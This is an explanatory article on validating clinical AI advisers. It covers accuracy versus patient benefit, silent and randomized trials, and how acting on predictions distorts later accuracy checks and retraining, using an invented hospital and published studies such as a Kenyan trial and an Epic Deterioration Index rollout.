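# Randomized evaluation of AI decision support when deployment itself changes outcomes

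## What it means to validate an AI adviser

An AI adviser is software that gives a clinician a risk score, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals usually classify it as clinical decision support. Validating an adviser means gathering evidence that it works, which can mean either that its output is correct or that patients fare better because clinicians saw it. Evidence of correctness is far easier to collect, which makes it tempting to use in place of evidence of benefit.

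### Three kinds of adviser

A risk alert uses a patient's record (age, vital signs, laboratory results) to estimate the probability of a bad outcome, such as sepsis or death, and warns staff when that probability passes a threshold. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call such software predictive AI and distinguish it from language models, whose free-text answers can differ when the same query is repeated.

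An image or ECG reader looks for disease in a scan or in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. ECGs cost a twentieth as much and are ten times as common, but human experts cannot identify the disease from an ECG alone. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) reports early evidence that AI models can. If so, a cheap routine test would become a screening tool.

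The newest kind is a language model that checks a clinician's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which runs in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the version studied). The model returns a colour with a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a small bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on but can still overrule.

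### Accuracy and benefit

In each case the software affects the patient only through a person. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide this process into four steps in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*. The clinician must consider the recommendation and make a decision in light of it, the hospital must carry out that decision, and the treatment must change the outcome. If any step fails, even a very accurate model does not help patients. The steps are also hard to observe, because a patient may receive the treatment the model recommended when the clinician had already chosen it.

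In a trial of AI Consult, experts approved most of the alerts they reviewed, but the tool did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who deliver much of Kenya's primary care) to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians with the tool also wrote better notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other group's patients, which was not a significant difference.

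Results from the trial may help explain why the advice did not lead to better outcomes. Clinicians fully followed the advice behind those red alerts in 195 of the 1,000 cases and disregarded it in 232. Treatment also succeeded for 98% of patients whose clinicians had no AI help, so even good advice could have helped few more patients.

### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients. Its adviser is a risk alert that estimates each patient's chance of dying and flags 1,000 patients as high-risk, but no clinician sees the flags. Of the flagged patients, 20% die, as do 1% of the other 9,000, for a total of 290 deaths.

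| | Die | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| All patients | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 200 of 290, or 69%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Staff would meet four false alarms for every true one. Whether that is a bad ratio depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate more extensively when the estimated risk is above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one.

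Both figures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the invented hospital, the flag alone has an AUC of about 0.80, counting ties as half.

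AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, which statisticians call discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model gave its 1,000 flagged patients an average risk of 20%, the 200 deaths among them match that prediction. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC of 0.91 unchanged, although surgeons would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the operation they need. They also warn that good discrimination and calibration do not justify concluding that a model can guide decisions.

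### The quantity to estimate

None of the numbers in the table measures what would happen if clinicians saw the flags. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one if clinicians see the flag and one if they do not, and a hospital can observe only one of them. The unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual outcome.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For the invented hospital it is:

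deaths if clinicians see the flags − deaths if clinicians do not see the flags

A negative number means that the alert saves lives. The second term is 290. The first cannot be calculated from the table, however precisely we know the model's 69% and 20%. For instance, if clinicians act on only half the flags, and those are representative of all the flags, the alert cannot prevent 100 of the 200 deaths among flagged patients.

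*Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists five things an estimand should specify, and all five apply to the hospital. The population is all 10,000 admissions, including the 9,000 without a flag, since staff who hurry to flagged patients may neglect the others. The conditions are showing staff the flags and not showing them. The endpoint is death, and the summary measure is the difference in the number of deaths. The fifth is how to handle events after the start that complicate the comparison, such as a clinician never opening a flag. The hospital counts that patient's outcome like any other, because unread flags are part of what it gets when it buys an alert.

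Yang and colleagues distinguish several policies that "with the model" could describe. Clinicians may have to follow every recommendation or be allowed to modify it, and in either case the hospital may or may not always be able to deliver the chosen treatment. The same model can lead to a different number of deaths under each policy. Yang and colleagues don't assume that always following the model is best, since a clinician who overrides it may be correcting it. In the invented hospital, clinicians see the flags and then use their own judgment.

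### Why random assignment helps

Filling in the missing term by comparing patients whose clinicians saw the flag with patients whose clinicians did not risks confounding, a difference between the groups, other than the adviser, that also affects the outcome. If doctors mostly open flags for patients who already worry them, the flags will appear to increase deaths. If the best-staffed wards use the flags most, the benefits of better staffing will appear to come from the flags.

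Random assignment cuts this link. When a computer's coin toss decides whose flags the clinicians see, neither the patient's illness nor the doctor's hunch can influence the choice. An analyst can adjust for differences that somebody recorded, such as age. Chance assignment also balances those that nobody wrote down, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the standard guidance on reporting trials, count this among its main advantages. In symbols, let Z be 1 if the coin toss makes a patient's flag visible and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the patient dies, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the patient's two possible outcomes. Because Z has nothing to do with Y(1) or Y(0),

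E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side is the difference between two death rates that the hospital can observe. The right side is the estimand, expressed per patient.

The equation holds on average, but any single trial will stray from it. Hopewell and colleagues stress that randomization guarantees only that the remaining differences between groups come from chance, not that the groups will be similar. If the alert does nothing and coin tosses divide the 10,000 patients, the expected number of deaths in each group is 145 of the 290, but the actual number will fall between about 128 and 162 in 95 of 100 such trials. The two groups can easily differ by 20 or 30 deaths by chance.

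Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true value in, usually, 95 of 100 repetitions. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues compared the groups by an odds ratio, the odds of treatment failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so that 1 means no difference. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, they found an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, which shows how small the difference between the groups is. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the data are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm.

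Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Trial planners commonly aim for 80% or 90%. If the invented alert prevented one death in ten, the two groups of 5,000 would differ by about 15 deaths on average. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large, so the trial's power would be roughly one in seven. Detecting small effects requires very large trials, and trials that assign whole wards or clinicians need even more patients.

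### From old records to live patients

Developers usually begin with a retrospective test, running the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The better tests use patients from a different hospital or a later period than the training data. A retrospective test is quick, endangers nobody and can establish discrimination and calibration, but only for the patients in the records. In the ECG example, as Joshi and colleagues note, the records contain the correct diagnosis only for patients whom a doctor also sent for an echocardiogram. The disease is not equally common in that group and among all patients who have an ECG, so the positive predictive value may differ too.

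The next step is a silent trial, in which the hospital runs the adviser on live patients but hides its output from clinicians. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also list the names silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation. The researchers freeze the model first, so that they test one fixed version. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials on digital pathology slides, cites a recent review that counted 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Terms and reporting still vary a good deal between evaluations, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes the lack of any formal guidance.

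Silent trials reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection. On 523 kidneys from live patients, the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every one. The cause was the file format, since the original images were compressed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. The researchers had first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

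At this stage a hospital can also learn, at little risk, how often data are missing, whether predictions arrive in time to be useful, how many alerts a ward would receive and where to set the threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI chest X-ray reader that ran first in shadow mode. Hospital governance teams approved the work as a service evaluation because the reader's output could not affect patient care.

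For the invented hospital, a silent trial would produce the table above. Since nobody acts on the flags, the 200 and the 90 are deaths without the adviser, and responses to the flags do not distort the sensitivity of 69%. But a silent trial cannot show how many patients would die with the adviser in use, which is the other term of the estimand. A silent trial tests technical and workflow suitability, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) puts it, and benefit needs a separate comparative evaluation.

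Deployment begins when clinicians can see the adviser's output and may act on it. Only then can the adviser help or harm a patient, and only then can anyone learn whether clinicians open its alerts, trust them too much or override them. Some published pathways put a randomized trial at this point, before routine use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, sets out six stages, including a silent trial, a small study of how clinicians use the tool, a randomized trial and surveillance, in that order.

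Many hospitals will be tempted to go straight from the silent trial to surveillance. According to Fosset and colleagues, surveillance lets a hospital monitor the model's technical performance, as well as deaths and lengths of stay among patients exposed to it. But the hospital cannot attribute a change in deaths to the adviser, because surveillance includes no group without it. Even the technical figures no longer mean what they did in the silent trial, because clinicians who act on a flag may prevent the death that would have confirmed it.

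## How acting on a prediction spoils later checks of its accuracy

In the invented hospital's silent trial, 290 of 10,000 patients died, and 200 of those deaths were among the 1,000 patients whom the model flagged. Suppose the hospital now deploys the alert, admits another 10,000 patients just like the first, and measures the alert's accuracy again with the same formulas. The result depends on what clinicians do with the flags.

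### Three deployments of the same alert

In deployment A, clinicians examine flagged patients sooner and treat them earlier, which reduces deaths among them from 200 to 100. In deployment B, clinicians read the flag as a sign that treatment is futile. They send fewer flagged patients to intensive care and stop treatment earlier, and 300 flagged patients die. In deployment C, clinicians do not react to the flag, and 200 flagged patients die, as before. In each deployment, the 9,000 patients without a flag receive their usual care, and 90 of them die.

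| | Silent trial | A: treat earlier | B: give up sooner | C: ignore the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients | 200 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| All deaths | 290 | 190 | 390 | 290 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% | 77% | 69% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Every column uses the same model, which is equally good at identifying patients who would die under usual care. A hospital that judged the alert by its accuracy would drop it in A, where it saves 100 lives, and praise it in B, where it causes 100 extra deaths. In C, the accuracy figures stay the same because the alert has no effect.

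The algebra is short. If D flagged patients die, then

sensitivity = D / (D + 90)

positive predictive value = D / 1,000

specificity = 8,910 / (9,910 − D)

Specificity is the share of survivors the model does not flag. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. All these figures rise with D, so the alert looks more accurate when more flagged patients die. An alert that saved every flagged patient would have a sensitivity of zero and an AUC of 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

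Only the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who survive, stays at 99% throughout. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this value must stay constant when a model affects care only through its alerts. It could change if staff neglected unflagged patients to hurry to the flagged ones. Even when it stays constant, it doesn't help distinguish A from B.

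*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses two plausible hypothetical cases to show how acting on a prediction can make it look wrong or help it come true. In the first, a model warns up to six hours ahead that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. In the second, a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with failing lungs, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. If the hospital then retrains the model on such cases, the model may give the next similar patient no chance of survival.

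*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from prophecies that change only how the outcome comes about. Of the 300 flagged patients who die in B, 200 would have died anyway and 100 would have lived. All 300 may have died after staff gave up on them, and their records don't show which 100 would have lived, so experience on the ward gives clinicians no reason to doubt the flag.

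### When a rising AUC means harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out exactly when a model behaves like the alert in B. They keep the setting small. Patients differ in one feature with two values, such as a fast-growing or slow-growing tumour. There is one treatment, which a patient receives or doesn't, and one outcome, which happens or doesn't. Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or treated no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.

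In this setting, a model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It is *harmful* to a group of patients if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. A model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

In one example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. Experts advise using it less because of its side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients most likely to live six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model gives those patients a poor prognosis and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped and kept giving it to patients it doesn't help. Patients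 with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the groups and raises the model's AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the predicted outcome is desirable, such as survival, and the treatment never makes either group worse off, the model will be self-fulfilling whatever its AUC on historical data. A high AUC on old records, even from an outside hospital, therefore does not rule this out.

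They also list what a change in AUC implies in each version of the setting:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Policy before deployment | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome; treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad outcome; treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
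| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because the old policy treated both groups alike and the new one changes care for only one of them. Deaths in the other group don't change, so any movement in the AUC must come from the group whose care changed. Deployment A belongs in the top row because nobody used to get the urgent response and flagged patients now do, so the falling AUC means that patients benefited. Deployment B belongs in the bottom row because everyone used to get full treatment and staff now reserve it for patients likely to survive. The radiotherapy centre also belongs in the bottom row.

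Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after deployment for a range of invented populations to see whether such cases occur only under extreme conditions. They kept only treatments that help on average, since regulators rarely approve ones that don't. They still found harmful self-fulfilling models, including some whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 and some where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

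The assumptions are strict, and few hospitals meet them. Before a model is introduced, hospitals rarely give a treatment to every patient or to none. In the invented hospital, doctors surely gave some high-risk patients urgent care before the alert existed. Real models use dozens of features and give a continuous score, and clinicians don't follow thresholds mechanically. van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work, and their table cannot be used to interpret a change in AUC unless the assumptions hold. The warning still applies, because a steady or rising AUC does not guarantee safety even in the simple case, so it cannot do so in general.

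### Calibration before and after deployment

Acting on predictions can also distort calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed ones. If the model gives flagged patients an average risk of 20%, it predicts twice as many deaths among them as occur in deployment A, and too few in B. It stays calibrated only in C.

This is an instance of a theorem. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on historical data, and the hospital then uses it to treat some patients and not others, it can stay calibrated only if deployment changed no group's outcomes. The proof rests on one line. For any group of patients,

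risk after − risk before = (share treated after − share treated before) × (risk if treated − risk if untreated)

A calibrated model's prediction for a group equals the group's observed risk. If the same prediction is right both before and after deployment, the group's risk did not change, so either its treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

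The step from scores to groups depends on the two-valued feature, which ensures that each score belongs to a single group. With richer data, different kinds of patient share a score, and benefits to some can cancel harms to others. Suppose early treatment helps 500 of the 1,000 flagged patients and harms the other 500, and 100 in each half would die without the alert. With the alert, 50 die in the first half and 150 in the second. The total is still 200, so the model is still calibrated at 20%, and the flag's sensitivity, predictive value and AUC are unchanged, although the alert has changed who dies.

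If a model is calibrated at every score, the expected number of deaths equals the sum of the predicted risks. The same mix of patients has the same sum before and after deployment, so an alert that leaves the model calibrated has not reduced the expected number of deaths.

A loss of calibration is harder to interpret. In A, the model predicts 200 deaths among flagged patients and 100 occur. The difference measures the number of lives the alert saved only if 20% of those patients would still have died without it, and other changes in hospital care may have changed that rate.

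### A target that moves twice

The outcome that a model predicts can shift for two reasons. One is that medicine changes between the collection of training records and deployment, and keeps changing afterwards. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, cite a sepsis model that had to be decommissioned after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the incoming data. The definition of an outcome can also change. Fosset and colleagues recount that new international criteria for sepsis in 2016 replaced general signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction, and that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one.

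The other reason is deployment, because clinicians who see a prediction act on it. Their action may alter the outcome, as in A and B, or keep it out of the record. For example, if doctors order echocardiograms mainly for patients flagged by the ECG reader in the previous section, they will seldom discover the disease it missed, and its recorded sensitivity will be too high. This can happen even though no response to the reader's output can change whether it was right, since the disease it looks for is already present. Vaid and colleagues regard diagnostic models as immune to altered outcomes for that reason.

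Accuracy figures cannot separate a change in patients' underlying risk from the effect of the alert, because one can cancel out the other. Suppose a winter virus doubles flagged patients' risk of death, so that 400 of them would die without the alert, and the alert halves those deaths to 200. If the virus does not affect the other patients, 90 of them die as usual. Every accuracy figure, including calibration, then matches the silent trial, and the hospital's analysts would conclude that staff are ignoring the flags, even though the alert has saved 200 lives.

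### Retraining on altered outcomes

The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on recent records, but after deployment those records include outcomes that the model helped to produce. A model retrained on deployment A's records would estimate a 10% risk of death for patients like those flagged, which is half their risk without the alert.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe the change in what the model estimates. Let X stand for what the hospital knows about a patient, and Y for the outcome. The original model ρ₀ estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for patients like this one. Its replacement ρ₁ estimates

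E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

which is the average outcome for such patients when staff have seen ρ₀ and acted on it. If the hospital then replaces ρ₀ with ρ₁, staff no longer see the warning that kept those patients safe. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, a later assessment finds little influenza, and someone concludes that vaccination is unnecessary. A drug that raises the risk of emergency admission works the same way: doctors who see the first score take patients off it, and a new score fitted to the results will underestimate its danger.

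Repeated updates can cause recurring harm. Suppose clinicians in the invented hospital respond only when the predicted risk is above 15%, and their response halves the risk. The first model predicts 20%, so clinicians act and 10% of patients die. The second model, trained on that year's data, predicts 10%, so nobody acts and 20% die. The third predicts 20% again. Every other year, 100 more patients die than if the hospital had kept the first model.

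Predictions can settle when clinicians respond to them less strongly. Suppose clinicians do more as the predicted risk rises, so that the actual risk is 20% minus half of the predicted risk. The first model again predicts 20%, and 10% of patients die. The next predicts 10%, and 15% die. In the following two rounds, 12.5% and 13.75% die, and the rate eventually settles at 13.3%. The model then correctly predicts the death rate that results from its use, and retraining no longer changes its predictions. But 133 of the 1,000 flagged patients now die each year, compared with 100 if the hospital had kept the first model. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updates tend toward alternating between two values when actual risk falls steeply enough as predicted risk rises, and converge when it falls gently enough. They consider neither result desirable.

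The settled model also shows why the calibration theorem requires calibration both before and after deployment. The model is perfectly calibrated after deployment and still prevents 67 deaths, because its 13.3% prediction would not have matched the historical records.

Vaid and colleagues tried to measure the damage by simulation. They trained a model on intensive-care records to predict death, simulated its deployment, and changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the cycle. When the alerts averted only 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, a single retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors receiving a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Part of this decline in performance came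 from a separate assumption in the simulation, that neglect killed 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated as low-risk.

Acting on one model's predictions can also reduce another model's accuracy. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues first deployed a model for acute kidney injury and then developed a new model for death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the kidney alerts were highly effective, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The new model's developers might not know that the kidney model had influenced their records.

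The loop can also run the other way, as in deployment B. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates clinicians who give palliative care to patients the model wrongly predicts will die. Each false alarm that clinicians trust then enters the records as a death, and the next model learns from it. In the simulation, which used 31,269 intensive-care stays, the false-alarm rate among survivors started at 20% and rose with each update. The AUC barely changed, because it measures only how the model ranks patients, and retraining raised everyone's predicted risk without changing the ranking much. In one comparison, a model that was never updated outperformed one retrained each year on these records. The false-alarm rate rose more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less.

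All of this belongs to a wider subject called performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A traffic app that forecasts congestion sends drivers elsewhere, and the congestion fails to appear. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, credit the formal framework to work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. Its central device is a transition map, written Tr:

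d₁ = Tr(d₀, θ)

Here d₀ is the distribution of patients and outcomes before deployment, θ is the model, and d₁ is the distribution after people have reacted to it. A conventional accuracy test measures the error of θ on d₀, and a test after deployment measures it on d₁. Deployments A, B and C share d₀ and θ and differ only in Tr, the part the hospital doesn't know.

Rodemann and colleagues study how well a model trained on a sample will predict for the wider population when both react to it. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population defies them, so the model can look far more accurate in a pilot than in the full rollout. They apply their results to a job centre that offers training to people whom a model expects to stay unemployed. The more people the centre sends to training, the weaker the guarantee that the model will predict well for the whole population.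 Hospitals face the same trade-off, because the more outcomes an alert changes, the fewer unaffected ones remain to learn from.

### Three attempts to repair the check

Analysts could try to recover the alert's true accuracy by excluding treated patients, adjusting for treatment or relying on the silent trial. To illustrate each method, suppose that clinicians in deployment A act on the alerts for half of the flagged patients, the 500 who look sickest at the bedside.

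| | Patients | Would die without the alert | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, clinicians act | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged, clinicians don't act | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

Excluding the 500 patients whom clinicians treated leaves 50 deaths among 500 flagged patients and 90 among unflagged patients. The predictive value is then 10% instead of 20%, and the sensitivity is 36% instead of 69%, which is further from the truth than the 53% calculated without the exclusion. Exclusion fails because clinicians chose whom to treat, so the flagged patients who remain are those who looked least ill. If clinicians had acted on every flag, no flagged patients would remain to check.

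Excluding flagged patients may work better for retraining a model than for checking its accuracy. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every newly flagged patient came close to the best possible result, partly because retraining still used the original, unaltered data. Vaid and colleagues found that exclusion helped but didn't fully restore performance. They also noted that it requires a record of which alerts clinicians acted on. Without one, a hospital may have to discard the data from every flagged patient.

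*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a milder version, which gives less weight to outcomes the prediction influenced. It also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do poorly. But doctors who overrule a prediction usually have a reason, perhaps that the patient looks stronger than the data suggest, so survival in that group doesn't show how untreated patients would have fared with treatment.

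An analyst could instead keep everyone and adjust for treatment by comparing treated with untreated patients at the same predicted risk. In the table, 10% of flagged patients die in both groups. The analyst would conclude that the treatment does nothing, when it prevented two-thirds of the deaths that would have occurred among those who received it. The comparison is confounded by something the bedside doctor saw but the database does not record.

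Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the problem worse, as Ansari and colleagues explain. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model learns to associate treatment with higher risk and raises the predicted risk of patients whom treatment has just made safer. Vaid and colleagues also saw models rely too heavily on the extra input and then do worse on new patients.

Ansari and colleagues offer a more careful correction. They estimate how many outcomes the alert changed and put them back:

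true predictive value = observed predictive value + (outcomes averted / patients flagged)

In deployment A this gives 10% + 100/1,000 = 20%, the correct value, and the same step restores the sensitivity to 69%. In their simulations the corrected figures were close to the true ones. But the formula requires the number of deaths averted, which is what the evaluation is trying to estimate, so the hospital can't use it to check the alert's accuracy until it knows how many deaths the alert prevents.

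Ansari and colleagues obtain that number by multiplying the effect of the treatment by the increase in its use. In the invented hospital, 500 extra patients received a treatment that lowered their risk of death by 20 percentage points, which gives 100 lives saved. The 20-point figure could come from a randomized trial of the treatment if the trial's patients resembled those treated because of the alert. Otherwise the hospital must estimate the effect from its own records and assume that it has measured every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, an assumption that no data can confirm.

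The silent trial allows another correction, which doesn't require an estimate of the treatment's effect. The alert did not influence the 290 deaths in that trial. If 290 patients would also have died after deployment without the alert, and 90 unflagged patients died with it, then 200 flagged patients would have died without the alert. This gives the original 69% and 20%.

The correction uses the 290 deaths from the silent trial, which may no longer be the number to expect without the alert. Suppose better nursing has since cut deaths by a fifth in every group and the alert has no effect. Then 160 flagged and 72 unflagged patients die, 232 in all. The correction still assumes 290 deaths without the alert, so it counts the 58 lives saved by better nursing as saved by the alert. Any before-and-after comparison is open to this error. The correction also puts the sensitivity at 75% and the predictive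 value at 22%, when the true figures are 69% and 16%. Ansari and colleagues call the assumption that nothing else has changed untestable, since the deaths that would have occurred without the alert can no longer be observed. To measure them again, the hospital would have to hide the flags, either for all patients for a time or for a small random group of patients for as long as it uses the alert.

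## What comparisons without randomization can and cannot show

A hospital that shows every flag can still compare this year's patients with last year's, patients whose clinicians answered the alert with patients whose clinicians did not, or patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Deployment makes accuracy figures unreliable, but routine records can sometimes still help validate a deployed adviser, because measuring its accuracy and estimating its effect require different data.

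Measuring the alert's accuracy requires outcomes that the alert did not influence, because accuracy depends on whether flagged patients would have died under usual care. Estimating its effect uses the influenced outcomes, comparing deaths with the alert to deaths without it. In deployment A, the 100 prevented deaths lower the measured sensitivity, but they are also the benefit that the hospital wants to count. To estimate that benefit, the analyst lacks only a credible figure for deaths without the alert. Each design below takes that figure from patients who were not randomly assigned.

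The Epic Deterioration Index illustrates the difference between a score's accuracy and its effect on patients. The index, from the electronic health record company Epic, uses vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments to recalculate a patient's risk of rapid decline every 15 minutes. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six such scores on 362,926 patient encounters. The index was less accurate than NEWS, a score that a nurse can calculate by hand, and at its high-risk threshold it gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS. Yet evaluations at hospitals in New Jersey and California that acted on the index reported better outcomes. Both findings can be right, because a mediocre score may still help if it brings staff to the bedside sooner.

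### Before and after

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, connected the index to its rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who go to patients in sudden decline. When a score reached the highest-risk category, the software messaged the team. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) compared 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals before and after the change. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, which is consistent with the alerts bringing help to more patients.

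A before-and-after comparison treats the earlier patients as a stand-in for what would have happened to the later ones. In general,

deaths after − deaths before = effect of the adviser + change that would have happened anyway

and the records supply only the left side. The design works if the last term is zero.

RWJBarnabas was still completing its move to Epic's records when the index went live everywhere in March 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and it expected to finish that October. A new record system can change what staff write down and how quickly they see results. RWJBarnabas credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic notifications. A hospital that plans to copy the whole programme can reasonably evaluate that combination, but it would want to exclude the effects of the move to new records and of any general improvement in care over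 those years.

The raw percentages amount to a 24% fall in the odds of death, so adjusting for risk removed about a quarter of the apparent effect. This suggests that the later patients were less ill on the characteristics the researchers recorded, and they may also have differed on characteristics they did not record.

The index also helped determine which patients the study counted, because high-risk meant an index score above 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). This is risky because deployment can change the scores. Suppose the invented hospital's alert has no effect on survival, but nurses who know the score matters take vital signs more often. More patients then cross the threshold briefly, and the model flags another 250, of whom 10 die. The death rate among flagged patients falls from 20% (200 of 1,000) to 16.8% (210 of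 1,250). The rate among unflagged patients also falls, from 1% to 0.9%, because the patients who left that group were its sickest. Both rates improve, but the hospital still has 290 deaths. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If staff treat a patient early and the score stays below 60, a likely survivor never enters the high-risk group, so the group's death rate is higher.

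Counting deaths among all admissions avoids the problem because the count does not depend on who crossed the threshold. In 2024, six months after the systemwide launch, RWJBarnabas estimated that deaths among all its inpatients had fallen by 15%, or about 100 deaths. Becker's Hospital Review reported the estimate before any peer review, and other changes over the same period could also have affected it.

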